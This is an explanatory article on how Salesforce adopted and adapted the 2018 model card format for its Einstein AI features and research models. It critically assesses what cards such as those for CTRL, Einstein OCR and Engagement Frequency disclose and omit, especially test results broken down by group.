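# Salesforce's Model Cards for Einstein AI Products

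## The 2018 model card proposal and Salesforce's Einstein products

In April 2020 Salesforce, an American company that sells software for managing sales, marketing and customer service, published its first model card. A model card is a short public document that explains what a trained machine-learning model is for, how its makers built and tested it, and which uses it does not suit. On 29 September 2020 the company announced a collection of these cards in *Model Cards for AI Model Transparency*, covering research models and features of Einstein, the AI in its business software. By September 2026 Salesforce listed 21 of its own cards on its compliance website.

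Salesforce credited the model card format to Google. It comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), a paper by Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, nearly all of them at Google, who presented it in January 2019 at a conference on fairness and accountability in Atlanta. They complained that makers of electronic components supplied datasheets showing how a part behaves under different test conditions, while makers of machine-learning models supplied little or nothing similar. People therefore discovered faults only after a model was in use, often because those affected spoke up. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

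As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany every released model. Its intended readers included engineers comparing models, companies deciding whether to buy one, policymakers, and the people a model makes predictions about, who might use the card to seek redress. The card was meant to complement, not replace, the longer documents that other researchers had proposed for datasets.

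### The nine sections

The authors suggested nine headings, which developers could adapt to the model and its readers.

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version this is, what type of model it is, how the developers trained it, the licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developers had in mind, together with out-of-scope uses, meaning neighbouring tasks that a reader might wrongly try. The inspiration was the warning label on food and toys. One of the paper's examples reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".
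3. Factors: the groups of people, the instruments (a type of camera, say) and the environments (poor light, humid air) across which performance may vary, and which of these the developers actually tested.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, the score at which the model's output turns from a no into a yes, and the uncertainty in the figures.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, why the developers chose them and how they prepared them. Some should be public, so that outsiders can use them too.
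6. Training data: ideally, as much detail as for the evaluation data.
7. Quantitative analyses: the test results, separately for each factor and for combinations of factors.
8. Ethical considerations: whether the model uses sensitive data or bears on matters such as health and safety, what harms the developers foresaw, and what they did about them.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as a relevant group missing from the test data.

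Most of this is ordinary good record-keeping. The seventh heading is more demanding because it calls for disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 people, and it errs on 5% of the 900 in one group and 30% of the 100 in another. It makes 75 errors in all (45 plus 30), so the developers can truthfully advertise an error rate of 7.5%. People in the smaller group couldn't tell from that figure that the model is wrong about almost one in three of them.

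Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" cites the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories, so it could not have discriminated. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men. Separate tables of hiring by sex and by race would not have shown this. The paper therefore calls for intersectional results, which cover people who share two or more characteristics.

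Which type of error is measured matters as much as which groups are compared. A false positive is a wrong yes and a false negative is a wrong no, and people affected by a system in different ways worry about different errors. In the paper's example, people running a surveillance system want few false negatives, while the people being watched want few false positives. The paper recommends publishing all the error rates and noting which ones the developers tried hardest to reduce. It also links these rates to formal definitions of fairness. A model with equal false negative rates across groups satisfies equality of opportunity, and one with equal false positive rates as well satisfies the stricter equality of odds.

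### The two sample cards

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two completed cards as examples. The first documents a neural network that classifies photographs of faces as smiling or not smiling. It was tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, using age and gender labels that annotators had assigned by appearance. The card reports four error rates: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong). At a decision threshold of 0.5, all four were between 0.04 and 0.14.

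The results were less even when broken down by group. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for anyone else, meaning that when the model detected a smile on an older man, it was more often wrong. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning that the model missed more of their real smiles. The authors concluded that the detector might suit an application that picks out "fun moments" from an album but might be a poor choice for a diverse audience. The card rules out using the detector to identify emotion. It has no results by race or skin type because no public dataset of smiles carried those labels. The card acknowledges this gap, which is sizeable because errors on darker-skinned women were part of the paper's own case for model cards.

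The second card covers a classifier from Perspective API, a service that rates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw, the company that developed it, meant it to assist human moderators, not replace them. The card's measure was pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Pinned AUC applies the same measure to comments that mention one identity term, mixed with a sample of other comments. If the word "gay" by itself raises the scores of harmless comments, the pinned AUC for that term drops.

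The test set consisted of synthetic sentences made by inserting different identity terms into templates. Version 1 of the classifier performed poorly on several terms, above all "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched what some users had already noticed. Version 5, released after work to reduce the bias, performed far more evenly across the terms. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" concludes that a team that had written such a card at launch might have caught the problem sooner, and that every new release needs an updated card because each card describes only one version.

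### What a company may leave out

Mitchell and colleagues expect corporations to disclose less than academic groups, and they write that the model details section should not be read as a demand to "reveal proprietary training techniques". Where training data is proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, they ask only for basic details of how it is distributed over groups, plus anything else that would alert a reader to likely biases. Their own toxicity card, for example, describes its training data as proprietary but says it includes comments, labelled by paid annotators, from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times.

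These concessions are sensible if the aim is to get companies to take part at all. They also let a card follow the proposal fully while disclosing little, since "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes its list of sections as neither complete nor exhaustive and sets no penalty for leaving one empty.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. The paper calls it unlikely, at least in the near term, that cards could be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not. It therefore presents the card as one tool among many, alongside third-party audits, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and better channels for user complaints. In practice, few datasets suitable for disaggregated evaluation existed, and it is not always clear how to label people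 by race or gender, or whether to do so at all.

Some of the worry has proved justified. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 public model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions derived from the proposal; 30 of the documents did not claim to be model cards and served as a baseline. Only 32% gave out-of-scope uses, 35% discussed bias or ethics in any form, and fewer than 10% gave concrete measurements to support an ethical claim. Companies' cards did better than most, scoring highest on 11 of the 22 questions. But Bhat and colleagues checked only whether information was present, not whether it was correct, so their percentages are a generous estimate of how many documents would satisfy a careful reader.

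### What Einstein is

Einstein is Salesforce's brand name for AI features across its sales, marketing, service and analytics software. The company licenses the rights to Albert Einstein's name from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Salesforce's *Set Up Sales Cloud Einstein* (2023) describes several of the sales features. One scores leads (potential customers) from 1 to 99, and another scores opportunities (deals under negotiation) on the same scale. Others forecast a team's revenue or suggest new contacts from its email and calendar. Some editions of the software include the package, and customers on other editions pay extra for it.

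Salesforce has recently used the Einstein brand somewhat less in favor of Agentforce, its name for its AI agents. It renamed Sales Cloud Agentforce Sales in October 2025. But Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026), published in May, still lists Sales Cloud Einstein as a product, with lead scoring among its features.

The people who use Einstein are mostly office workers at Salesforce's client companies. In a February 2018 interview on Salesforce's own site, Vitaly Gordon, then its vice president of data science, said the company had more than 150,000 clients and described two of them (Salesforce, 2018). A large American bank used Einstein to decide which prospects its loan officers should approach first, based on the prospects' financial goals and life events. The furniture retailer Room & Board used it to choose products for marketing emails, and reported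 a 150% higher conversion rate among customers who engaged with the recommendations and clicked through. That figure shows little about the model, since customers who click on a product are more likely to buy it however it was chosen. The bank example is more relevant to model cards because the prospects Einstein ranks are not Salesforce customers and may never learn they were scored.

### One model per customer, or one for many

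Mitchell and colleagues had in mind a released model with a fixed, numbered version, which its makers can run on a test set before they publish the results. Unlike the smile detector, much of Einstein does not fit that description.

In August 2018 Salesforce open-sourced TransmogrifAI, the software it had written to build Einstein's models automatically. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that the company had to run a standalone model for every customer to keep their records separate. Shubha Nabar gave the engineers' reasoning in *Open Sourcing TransmogrifAI*, writing that businesses will not accept having their data shared with competitors. Even if Salesforce could pool the data, Nabar argued, "it makes absolutely no sense to do so", because each company keeps different fields, follows different procedures and introduces different biases. By then thousands of these per-customer models were making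 more than 3 billion predictions a day.

No data scientist could tune so many models by hand, so TransmogrifAI does the work in stages. It first infers what kind of information each field holds, such as a phone number, a postcode or a category, and converts the fields into numbers that an algorithm can use. Then it discards fields that would mislead the model. Nabar gives the example of a field called "Closed Deal Amount", which seems to predict perfectly which deals will close, but only because staff fill it in after a deal has closed. The field is blank for deals still under negotiation, so a model that relied on it would be useless. Finally, the software tries several algorithms and keeps the one with the lowest average error on held-back data. Two customers with the same Einstein feature may therefore end up with models that differ in their inputs and even in their type. In *EFlow*, an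 account of the system that schedules this work, Deliu reports tens of thousands, and in some cases hundreds of thousands, of independent model lifecycles, with at least one model per customer.

A small or new company has too few records to train a model of its own. About two years after Nabar dismissed the idea, Salesforce (2021) described a global model for lead scoring in its Winter '21 release notes, trained on anonymous, aggregated data from many customers. Until then, a company had needed 1,000 new leads and 120 conversions within six months to switch the feature on, and the global model removed that requirement. By 2023 opportunity scoring also had a global model, for customers with fewer than 200 deals won and 200 lost in the past two years.

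Salesforce, not the customer, chooses between the two kinds of model. Once a customer has enough records, Salesforce trains a model on them, compares it with the global one and uses whichever gives better results. In *Salesforce Einstein*, an article based on an interview with a Salesforce product manager, Marshall (2023) adds that features such as opportunity scoring rebuild their models about every ten days, and that customers can check on their setup page which kind they have. A customer's data goes into the global pool unless the customer asks Salesforce's support staff to leave it out.

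A global model is close to what the 2018 format assumes, and its makers could fill in all nine sections. For per-customer models, Salesforce can describe the intended use, the kinds of input and the ethical risks, because these apply to the whole feature. The model type, training data and test results are specific to each customer and may change within two weeks. Salesforce could publish average results across all its customers, but, as with the 7.5% in the invented example, a company could not tell from the card whether its own model performed badly.

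## The first Salesforce cards in 2020 and how the company presented them

Salesforce's first model card documented CTRL, a text generator unrelated to Einstein that the company's researchers had released in September 2019 for anyone to download. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) described it in *CTRL* as the largest language model yet released to the public, with 1.63 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

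### CTRL and the review before its release

Like other language models, CTRL generates text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developers put a label, called a control code, at the front of each training passage to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a Reddit forum. The model learned how text from each source tends to read, so users can pick a label to get that kind of text. Starting from the words "A knife", CTRL with the reviews label wrote a satisfied customer's account of cutting meat, and with the horror label it wrote a scene with a scream and a weeping spider.

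CTRL can also use the labels in reverse, ranking its sources by how likely each one was to produce a given sentence. Keskar and colleagues treated all sources as equally likely at the outset so that the biggest ones would not dominate the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie." the model put a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions first. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations came first. The researchers warned that the ranking shows where similar language occurs, not whether a statement is true.

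Salesforce acknowledged in its launch post, *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, that people could use generated text to sway economic, political and social decisions, and that false attribution could harm individuals. Because of these risks, the company got comments before the release from experts at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, and from external members of its own Ethical Use Advisory Council.

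The research team also ran a foresight exercise, imagining ways people might misuse the model without estimating how likely each was. Keskar and colleagues argued that formal risk assessment had done a poor job of identifying the most profound effects of new technology. The team took some of its questions from an unpublished Partnership on AI draft, including "How would a science fiction author turn your research into a dystopian story?" It included the questions in the release notes and invited users to email their answers, but did not publish its own answers. The paper also does not report what the outside experts advised or whether their advice changed anything.

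In the release notes, Keskar and colleagues also asked anyone building a high-stakes application on CTRL to document it appropriately, and linked to the paper by Mitchell and colleagues. Salesforce was recommending model cards to its users before it had written one. The team added a card for CTRL on 20 April 2020, seven months after the release. By then the model had been available for six months through the popular software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

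The 2018 proposal called for releasing a card with each model. Early users of CTRL could read about the model's design and training data in the research paper. But the release notes' advice on what to avoid was mostly a short list of broad harms, such as violence, environmental destruction and human rights abuse, which was little help to someone deciding whether to use the model in a chatbot.

### What the CTRL card disclosed

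Hugging Face wrote its own card for CTRL, drawing on the one Salesforce had released and on the research paper. DEV.co's *ctrl*, a software agency's page about the model, summarises Hugging Face's card, so some of its details may not come from Salesforce's card.

According to the card, the developers intended CTRL for writing with a person, for further training on specialised text, and for research into detecting machine-written text. They advised against using it to generate text without human oversight. The main language was English, with some German, French and Spanish. To reduce misuse, they had removed undesirable sources from the training data and left out control codes for Instagram and Twitter. The card also warned that harmful stereotypes could appear in innocent-looking text, such as an apology containing a slur.

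The missing Instagram and Twitter codes and the warning about apologies are the most useful items here because both are specific and neither appears in the ethics section of the 2019 paper. DEV.co's summary contains no figures on how often such text appears. The format offered limited help with this because both sample cards in the 2018 paper were for classifiers, whose answers are right or wrong, while an invented product review has no obvious error rate.

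Salesforce later built a tool to recognise CTRL's output and gave that a card too. *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine-Generated Text* credits Xuanyu Zhou with most of the work, under Jesse Vig's leadership, and Kathy Baxter with ethical oversight. The team trained the detector on 250,000 documents by people and 250,000 by a language model. In tests on text from generators given extra training on news stories or Donald Trump's speeches, its accuracy ranged from 80.7% to 99.86%.

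Short sentences were harder to classify than long ones. A detector trained on text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, worked fairly well on CTRL's output, but one trained on CTRL's output did poorly on GPT-2's. This breakdown by condition is close to what Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, though the conditions were kinds of text rather than groups of people.

### The principles behind the cards

By 2020 Salesforce had a small AI ethics organisation, and it presented the cards as part of that work. A 5 August story on the company's news site (Salesforce, 2020) traces the effort to Baxter, a user-experience researcher who began helping Einstein teams look for ethical risks. Baxter wrote a job description for a dedicated role in 2018 and then took the job. A year's work laid the basis for the company's Trusted AI Principles, which commit it to AI that is responsible, accountable, transparent,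 empowering and inclusive. In 2019 Salesforce hired Paula Goldman as its first executive in charge of ethical and humane use.

The August story says an internal Data Science Review Board examined how teams collected data and whether they had removed bias from it. It also says the ethics staff persuaded the marketing team to target advertisements by interests and behaviour instead of demographics. They gave the example of makeup, where advertising only to women misses the men who buy it.

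The story has one sentence on model cards, stating that Salesforce "has also started publishing" them for global models. These models were the natural place to start with Einstein because many customers share each one.

### The announcement of 29 September 2020

Salesforce opened *Model Cards for AI Model Transparency* with the five principles and three commitments. The company promised to ask whether it should build an AI feature as well as whether it could, to explain its AI's predictions and recommendations clearly, and to outline the intended applications and potential impacts of what it built.

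Of the three commitments, only the one about applications and impacts closely matches what a model card contains. A card may record that someone asked whether to build a feature, but it is poor evidence of how seriously they considered the question. A card also describes the model in general, so it cannot tell a sales representative what raised a particular lead's score to 85. Salesforce had found that customers wanted to know why the software made a given recommendation, and that sales staff needed less detail than data scientists did. None of the commitments covers publishing test results or sets a date or a number of products.

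Salesforce called model cards "one key element" of its commitment to transparency and compared them to a nutrition label. The cards would give critical information about a model's inputs and outputs, the conditions under which it works best, and ethical considerations in its use. The comparison is generous. Nutrition labels are useful largely because regulators decide what goes on them, so a shopper can compare the sugar in two jars. Salesforce set no measurements that every card had to include. Its list also leaves out results for separate groups, which Mitchell and colleagues considered central, and the conditions under which models fail.

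Salesforce's wording plainly draws on the 2018 paper. The company credited "pioneering work done by Google" and wrote that model cards seek to standardise "documentation procedures to communicate the performance characteristics" of trained models. Mitchell and colleagues use almost the same words in their introduction to complain that no such standard procedures exist. Salesforce restated that complaint as the purpose of model cards and also kept the phrase "machine learning (ML) and artificial intelligence (AI) models".

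Salesforce changed the list of intended readers to developers, customers, journalists, industry analysts, policymakers, advocacy groups and consumers. It hoped that cards would help them "better understand the impact of our AI on individuals, communities, and society". Journalists and advocacy groups are sensible additions, since they are more likely than most people to read a technical document and object publicly to it. But the list does not separately include the people a model makes predictions about, whom the 2018 paper expected to use cards when seeking redress.

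"Consumers" comes closest to describing the people a model affects, though someone a bank's software ranks as a poor prospect may never have bought anything from the bank. Salesforce's purpose was also weaker, because it offered readers understanding, while Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind people with a grievance. Salesforce was aware of the people its models affected. In August, Yoav Schlesinger of its ethical AI team told the company's news site that protecting the privacy and interests of "our customers' customers" was a huge responsibility.

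### Which cards existed that day

Salesforce has revised the announcement several times, which makes its original list of cards hard to reconstruct. Copies updated in May 2023, August 2024 and May 2026 contain the same commitments, comparison and audiences in nearly identical words, so that text probably dates from 2020. The list of cards changed between those copies, and several entries were clearly added later, including CodeT5, a model for writing computer code released in 2021, and BLIP2, a model for images and text released in 2023.

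The CTRL card certainly existed, since the release notes date it to April. A card for Send Time Optimization, the Einstein feature that chooses when to send a marketing message, very likely existed too, because the August story links to it. Salesforce could have added the link when it edited the story in July 2021, but the text still describes research from April 2020 as its most recent example, which suggests that the editors changed little.

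The detector's card is harder to date. Salesforce's post about the detector cites OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so it dates from May 2020 at the earliest, but it could have appeared after September. Based on the available evidence, Salesforce certainly had one card on the day of the announcement, probably had a second, and may have had a few more.

### The optical character recognition card

The later lists include a card for Einstein OCR, which reads text in photographs and scanned documents. The version now on Salesforce's developer site is dated February 2022, so it may differ from anything the company published in 2020.

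Salesforce's *Einstein OCR Model Card* follows the 2018 format closely and is fairly informative about how the system works. One module finds text in an image, another converts it character by character, and a third tags the result as a name, a phone number or an address. The intended uses include reading vehicle identification numbers, business cards and price sheets. Out-of-scope uses include languages other than English, checkboxes and long passages of prose. The listed limitations include poor light, low resolution, skewed images and illegible handwriting. The model has no version numbers, because Salesforce sends each fix to every customer at once. This is convenient for customers but makes it harder to know which version of the software the test results apply to.

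The card gives an F1 score of 79.61 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of the system's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of the real text that it finds. The best research system scored 85.78 on the same public test. Salesforce calls the gap "just 6.17%", but it is 6.17 points, or about 7% of the better score. The company reasonably explains that the research system had been tuned to the test and could choose from a fixed list of words, which doesn't help with reading serial numbers.

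A bigger problem is that the test images show storefronts and street signs, while the model card's intended uses are mostly documents, cards and identification numbers. Salesforce says it measures the tagging of names and addresses with a separate F1 score but gives no result, so a company that wants to scan business cards learns little about how well the model will do it.

In the ethical section, Salesforce first claims that "underlying bias is not an issue" because the software reads characters without consulting a dictionary. It then concedes that the model sometimes recognises names from certain regional, ethnic or religious groups more accurately than others. Salesforce doesn't identify the groups or report the size of the difference, and disaggregated evaluation would have helped most here.

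### A card for simulations

In October 2020 Salesforce adapted the model card format for Foundation, a simulator rather than a trained model, adding what it called a Simulation Card when it released the software as open source. Foundation is the simulator for the company's AI Economist project, which looks for good tax policies in a simulated economy using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Baxter had consulted outside experts before the company published the research that April.

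VentureBeat lists its eight sections:

1. Simulation Details
2. Basic Information
3. Intended Use
4. Factors
5. Metrics
6. Quantitative Analyses
7. Ethical Considerations
8. Caveats and Recommendations

Salesforce changed the original nine sections by renaming Model Details, adding Basic Information, and dropping the sections on training data and evaluation data, presumably because a simulator produces data instead of learning from it. The Factors section kept its name but covers the simulation's modelling assumptions instead of groups and test conditions. Those assumptions are the right thing to disclose for a simulated economy, since a tax policy may work well there only because of how the designers assumed people behave.

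Salesforce argued that simulations needed their own card because designers build them to create particular scenarios and can introduce bias on purpose or by accident. Unlike a fixed dataset, a biased simulator can generate any number of datasets. "An unethical simulation poses an order-of-magnitude larger ethical risk," the company wrote in a passage that VentureBeat quotes. "Order-of-magnitude" is best read as a figure of speech, but the reasoning is sound, particularly if a government were to use the results as tax advice. The card's closing sections therefore give guidance on applying the simulator's output to the real world, or warn against it.

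Salesforce encouraged other developers to adopt the format, though VentureBeat doubted that any would. The company also promised cards for its own future simulations, and by May 2023 its list of cards included one for a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic and the American economy.

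## What the cards for Einstein marketing and sales features disclosed, 2021 to 2024

Salesforce's list of model cards, as revised on 26 May 2023, had 21 entries, including eleven for marketing features, two for sales and one for analytics. The marketing cards covered topics such as when to email someone, how often, and which products to recommend. The sales cards were for Opportunity Scoring and for Conversational Insights, which analyses sales calls. Lead scoring did not have a card yet. The analytics card was for a tool that detects the sentiment of text.

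The list gives no date for any card. Salesforce's *Einstein and Analytics* (2025), the manual for its marketing software, includes the text of several cards, but the dates in that text are for the models. Seven of those dates fall between May 2020 and October 2021. Send Time Optimization for email is dated October 2021, but its card very likely existed by August 2020, so Salesforce has probably revised at least that card.

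### The Engagement Frequency card

Einstein Engagement Frequency estimates how many marketing emails a company should send each person to be remembered without driving them to unsubscribe. The feature's card has much the same layout as the other marketing cards.

Salesforce says the method is matrix factorization but doesn't explain the term. The technique is common in software that recommends films or products, and it starts from a table. Here the table would have a row for each subscriber and a column for each sending frequency, such as one or three emails a week. Each cell would record how a subscriber responded at that frequency, and most cells would be empty because no subscriber has experienced every frequency.

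The algorithm gives each row and each column a short list of numbers. To predict a cell, it multiplies each number in the row's list by the matching number in the column's list and adds the products. It adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to the known cells, then predicts the empty cells the same way. If a subscriber's numbers were 0.8 and 0.1, and the numbers for three emails a week were 0.5 and 0.2, the predicted score would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. People who responded alike get similar numbers, which is how the model can use what Salesforce calls "data of other users with similar patterns". The model outputs a range of emails that should suit each subscriber and another range for the whole business unit.

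The model uses up to 90 days of records of emails sent, bounces, opens, clicks, unsubscribes and spam complaints, including the time of each, plus information on how the customer runs its campaigns. Salesforce excludes third-party data, demographic data and email content. It updates the models and scores about once a week.

The intended use is to sort people within an automated campaign by how many emails they should get. Salesforce rules out all other uses, such as using a person's current saturation to decide which emails to send them, or manually capping the number of emails per campaign. These examples are useful because a marketer might easily try either one. In the cards for Engagement Scoring, which predicts how likely each person is to respond, Salesforce also rules out all uses other than the intended one but gives no examples.

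A customer needs at least 10 subscribers and five different sending frequencies within 28 days. Several frequencies are needed because the method compares them. In one of the manual's examples, a marketer called Hassan gets no results because he sends the same weekly newsletter to everyone. Salesforce Ben, a website about the company's products, described the minimum data volumes as guardrails and as a sign that Salesforce was introducing AI responsibly. That seems generous, since the habits of 10 people are very weak evidence about anyone else's.

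### How the card compares with the 2018 format

The card has seven sections. Six correspond to headings that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, and Salesforce added one on how often it refreshes the model.

| 2018 heading | What the Engagement Frequency card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | Owner, model date, method, minimum data, eligible software editions and a contact address, but no version number |
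| Intended use | One use, and two examples of uses to avoid |
| Factors | Inputs and outputs, but no groups or conditions tested |
| Metrics | Three measures, without reasons, thresholds or uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | No section, only a mention of pilot customers |
| Training data | A statement that each model learns from one customer's data |
| Quantitative analyses | None |
| Ethical considerations | A statement that the model includes no demographic data |
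| Caveats and recommendations | No section, though the minimum data rules do some of this work |

The card describes the feature's purpose and inputs fairly well, but its performance poorly. Salesforce also gives some of the original headings a new meaning. Mitchell and colleagues used "environment" for conditions such as poor light, but Salesforce uses the heading to say that it trains and deploys the model in its own marketing software. This is true for every customer, so it can't help any of them predict when the model will perform badly.

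The card gives the model date as May 2020, but the manual mentions an upgrade to the feature in October 2020. The card's outputs also include a frequency range for mobile app notifications, while its inputs all relate to email. Salesforce seems to have edited the card as the product grew without updating the date or completing the list of inputs.

### Metrics without results

Salesforce says it monitors the spread of the input data, its sparsity (roughly, how much of the table is empty), and the correlation between the model's scores and past behaviour. Only the correlation is evidence of whether the model works. Salesforce doesn't publish a value for it or explain whether the past behaviour includes records held back from training.

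If a card names a metric without giving the result, readers can't learn from it what Salesforce found. Such a card doesn't report performance in the sense used by "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2018), which puts the choice of metrics and the results under separate headings.

Each customer has its own model, so Salesforce has no single score to publish. It could instead publish the median correlation across customers and the level that nine in ten models exceed, separately for small and large mailing lists. It appears to have these numbers, since it describes its metrics as aggregated and anonymised. It also says it validated the original model on data from a representative set of pilot customers, and it could report those results on one card.

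The defence is weaker for the Subject Line Tester because that model depends on data pooled from many customers. It uses an email's subject line to predict what share of recipients will engage with the email. Its card explains the method in more detail and names the algorithm, gradient boosted regression trees, which adds together many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. The card also lists inputs such as word count, emoji and question marks, and describes how the model balances a customer's own data against the pooled data.

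Salesforce also tracks this model's root mean squared error for every customer, but the card doesn't include those figures. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual rates, so misses of 1 and 7 percentage points give an error of 5 points. Users of the tool see a confidence rating from 1 to 5, but that doesn't help a company still deciding whether to buy it.

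Salesforce must also measure how well Opportunity Scoring performs, since it compares the results of the global model and a customer's own model to choose between them. The feature's setup guide, which is separate from the card, warns that if a company wins more than 90% of its deals, many of them could score above 90. At such a company, a score of 92 might describe an ordinary deal. This kind of warning belongs under the card's caveats.

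Even a high correlation would not show that Engagement Frequency gives good advice. In another of the manual's examples, a fundraiser, Cheri, divides donors into seven categories by gift size and emails each category on a different schedule. This gives the model the variety it needs, but it also ties email frequency to gift size. If large donors get more emails and open more of them, the model may treat the extra emails as the cause of the extra opens. Its scores could match past behaviour closely and still be a bad guide to emailing small donors. The card doesn't mention this risk or any correction for it.

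### Leaving out demographic data

The ethics section of the Engagement Frequency card contains only an invitation to review the ethical factors and a claim that Salesforce leaves out demographic data "to avoid bias and other ethical risks". Leaving out this data helps protect privacy and stops the model from using recorded age or sex directly. It does not show that the model treats groups alike, because other data can correlate with those traits.

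Salesforce teaches this to its customers in *Use Einstein Discovery to Detect and Prevent Bias in Models*, a lesson on its training site. The lesson uses the example of a model that predicts late payment of invoices. It warns that US postal codes often correlate with race, partly because of discriminatory housing practices in the 1930s. It then shows that the account name is a 90% proxy for the postal code. Deleting the postal code would therefore leave much of its information in the model.

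Email behaviour could work similarly. According to the marketing manual, privacy changes in some email programs can register an open when nobody has read the message. If the use of those programs varies with age or income, the model could overestimate some groups' interest in email. Readers cannot tell from the card whether this happens. To find out, Salesforce would need to evaluate the model separately for each group, which requires demographic labels for testing even if the model is not trained on them.

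The Engagement Scoring cards include an example in which a marketer called Phil stops writing to people with low predicted engagement, and a wrong prediction makes some of them miss benefits or opportunities. The Engagement Frequency card doesn't include that warning. The stakes are low when the decision is whether someone gets two emails or four, but someone wrongly classed as saturated could miss benefits or opportunities in the same way.

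### Training data and the global pool

According to the card, each customer's Engagement Frequency model learns only from that customer's data. The manual's table of features also marks Engagement Frequency as using no global model. But Salesforce contradicts both in a note about the feature's dashboard, one page before the card, where it writes that Einstein assigns a contact with too little data a score "according to global model data".

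The note may be loosely worded. Send Time Optimization uses a general model of the customer's own sending to pick times for people with too little data, and the writer may have meant something similar by "global". Elsewhere, though, the manual uses the term in its usual sense, for a model trained on pooled data. The card and the table are probably right, but a customer with strict rules on data sharing would need to ask.

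The Subject Line Tester card has a clearer error. It repeats the assurance that "data from one Salesforce customer doesn't affect the behavior for another", although the model trains on data pooled across customers. Earlier, the card says that the model relies mostly on this global data for customers with few subject lines of their own, so other customers' data does affect their predictions. Salesforce probably either copied the sentence from its cards for per-customer models or meant only that customers cannot see each other's records.

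By May 2025, Salesforce left marketing customers' accounts out of the global pool unless they opted in, while it included sales customers' accounts by default. The Subject Line Tester works only for marketing customers who opt in.

### The model card generator

By May 2023 Salesforce had also added a model card generator to Einstein Discovery, a tool customers use to build their own predictions. The generator fills in part of a template with information from the model, including quality ratings, the distribution of outcomes in the training data, and each variable's correlation with the outcome. The customer writes the rest, including the intended uses, the ethical considerations, and which variables the builders dropped and why. The finished card omits any optional fields the customer leaves empty.

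Leaving out empty sections makes the document tidier but less informative, because an empty "ethical considerations" heading would at least show readers that nobody had written anything there.

The generator also adds a graph of disparate impact, meaning differences in outcomes between groups, to the ethics section. In the invoice lesson, 75% of customers in postal code A pay late and 45% in postal code B. Einstein Discovery uses the highest rate as its reference, so postal code B scores 45/75, or 60%. That is below the 80% threshold, so it highlights postal code B. The company using Einstein Discovery must first mark postal code as a sensitive variable, and if it marks no variables, it will presumably get no graph.

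The graph is easy to misread. Late payment is a bad outcome, so customers in the highlighted postal code pay more reliably. The percentages describe outcomes in the historical data, not the model's error rate for each group. A model could have very different error rates in two places with the same rate of late payment, and the graph would not show the difference.

The quality ratings also need care. Salesforce's *Evaluate a Model* explains that Einstein Discovery calculates performance from the dataset used to train the model. These results tend to overstate how well a model performs unless the software sets some records aside for testing, and even then they don't show how it will perform on next year's invoices.

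Having customers write the cards makes some sense, because a company that builds a model knows its purpose and data better than Salesforce does. But the customer also decides what to disclose, and the card goes to people who use the predictions, not necessarily to the people the predictions are about. The generator also weakens the argument that test results are impractical when each customer has its own model, since Salesforce can automatically put figures for an individual model on a card when the customer built the model. It could presumably do the same, privately, for the Engagement Frequency models it trains itself.

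### Whether readers can use a card

Even a card with complete figures would be useful only if readers understood it. The University of Colorado's *Marketing Cloud*, a guide for the university's staff, follows the Engagement Frequency card closely but explains the rule about five frequencies as a requirement to send five emails in 28 days. By Salesforce's definition, five emails to the same full list would count as one frequency, as Hassan discovered. The guide adds a useful warning, missing from the card, that the model counts emails from only one business unit. Someone who hears from several parts of the university may therefore be getting far more emails than the model shows.

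In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues studied this problem with 30 participants. The four researchers worked at Tableau (the analytics company that Salesforce owns), Salesforce Research and Hugging Face. They used a card for DistilBERT, a model adapted to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, rather than an Einstein card.

The study began with hour-long interviews with ten experts in machine learning, language technology, ethics and auditing. The experts thought aloud while looking at a standard model card, a report that breaks down performance by type of text, and a mock-up of an interactive card. All ten found the standard card too wordy to skim and doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand it or know how to act on it. Six objected to the jargon, and three said that even students in the field struggle with terms such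 as precision and recall.

Several experts disliked the ethics text, which described the training data as "fairly neutral". One called such statements a "cop-out" because they indicate that some bias exists without helping anyone find it. The breakdown of results by group also misled one expert at first, who thought the model did well on a particular group until they noticed how few examples it contained.

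Crisan and colleagues used these comments to build a working prototype. Users could type in their own sentences, upload data and define groups to test, and the card showed a warning when a group was too small. It also used plainer language and hid technical details until users asked for them. The researchers then interviewed 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in the field. Ten rarely or never wrote code, and the other ten wrote it at least weekly.

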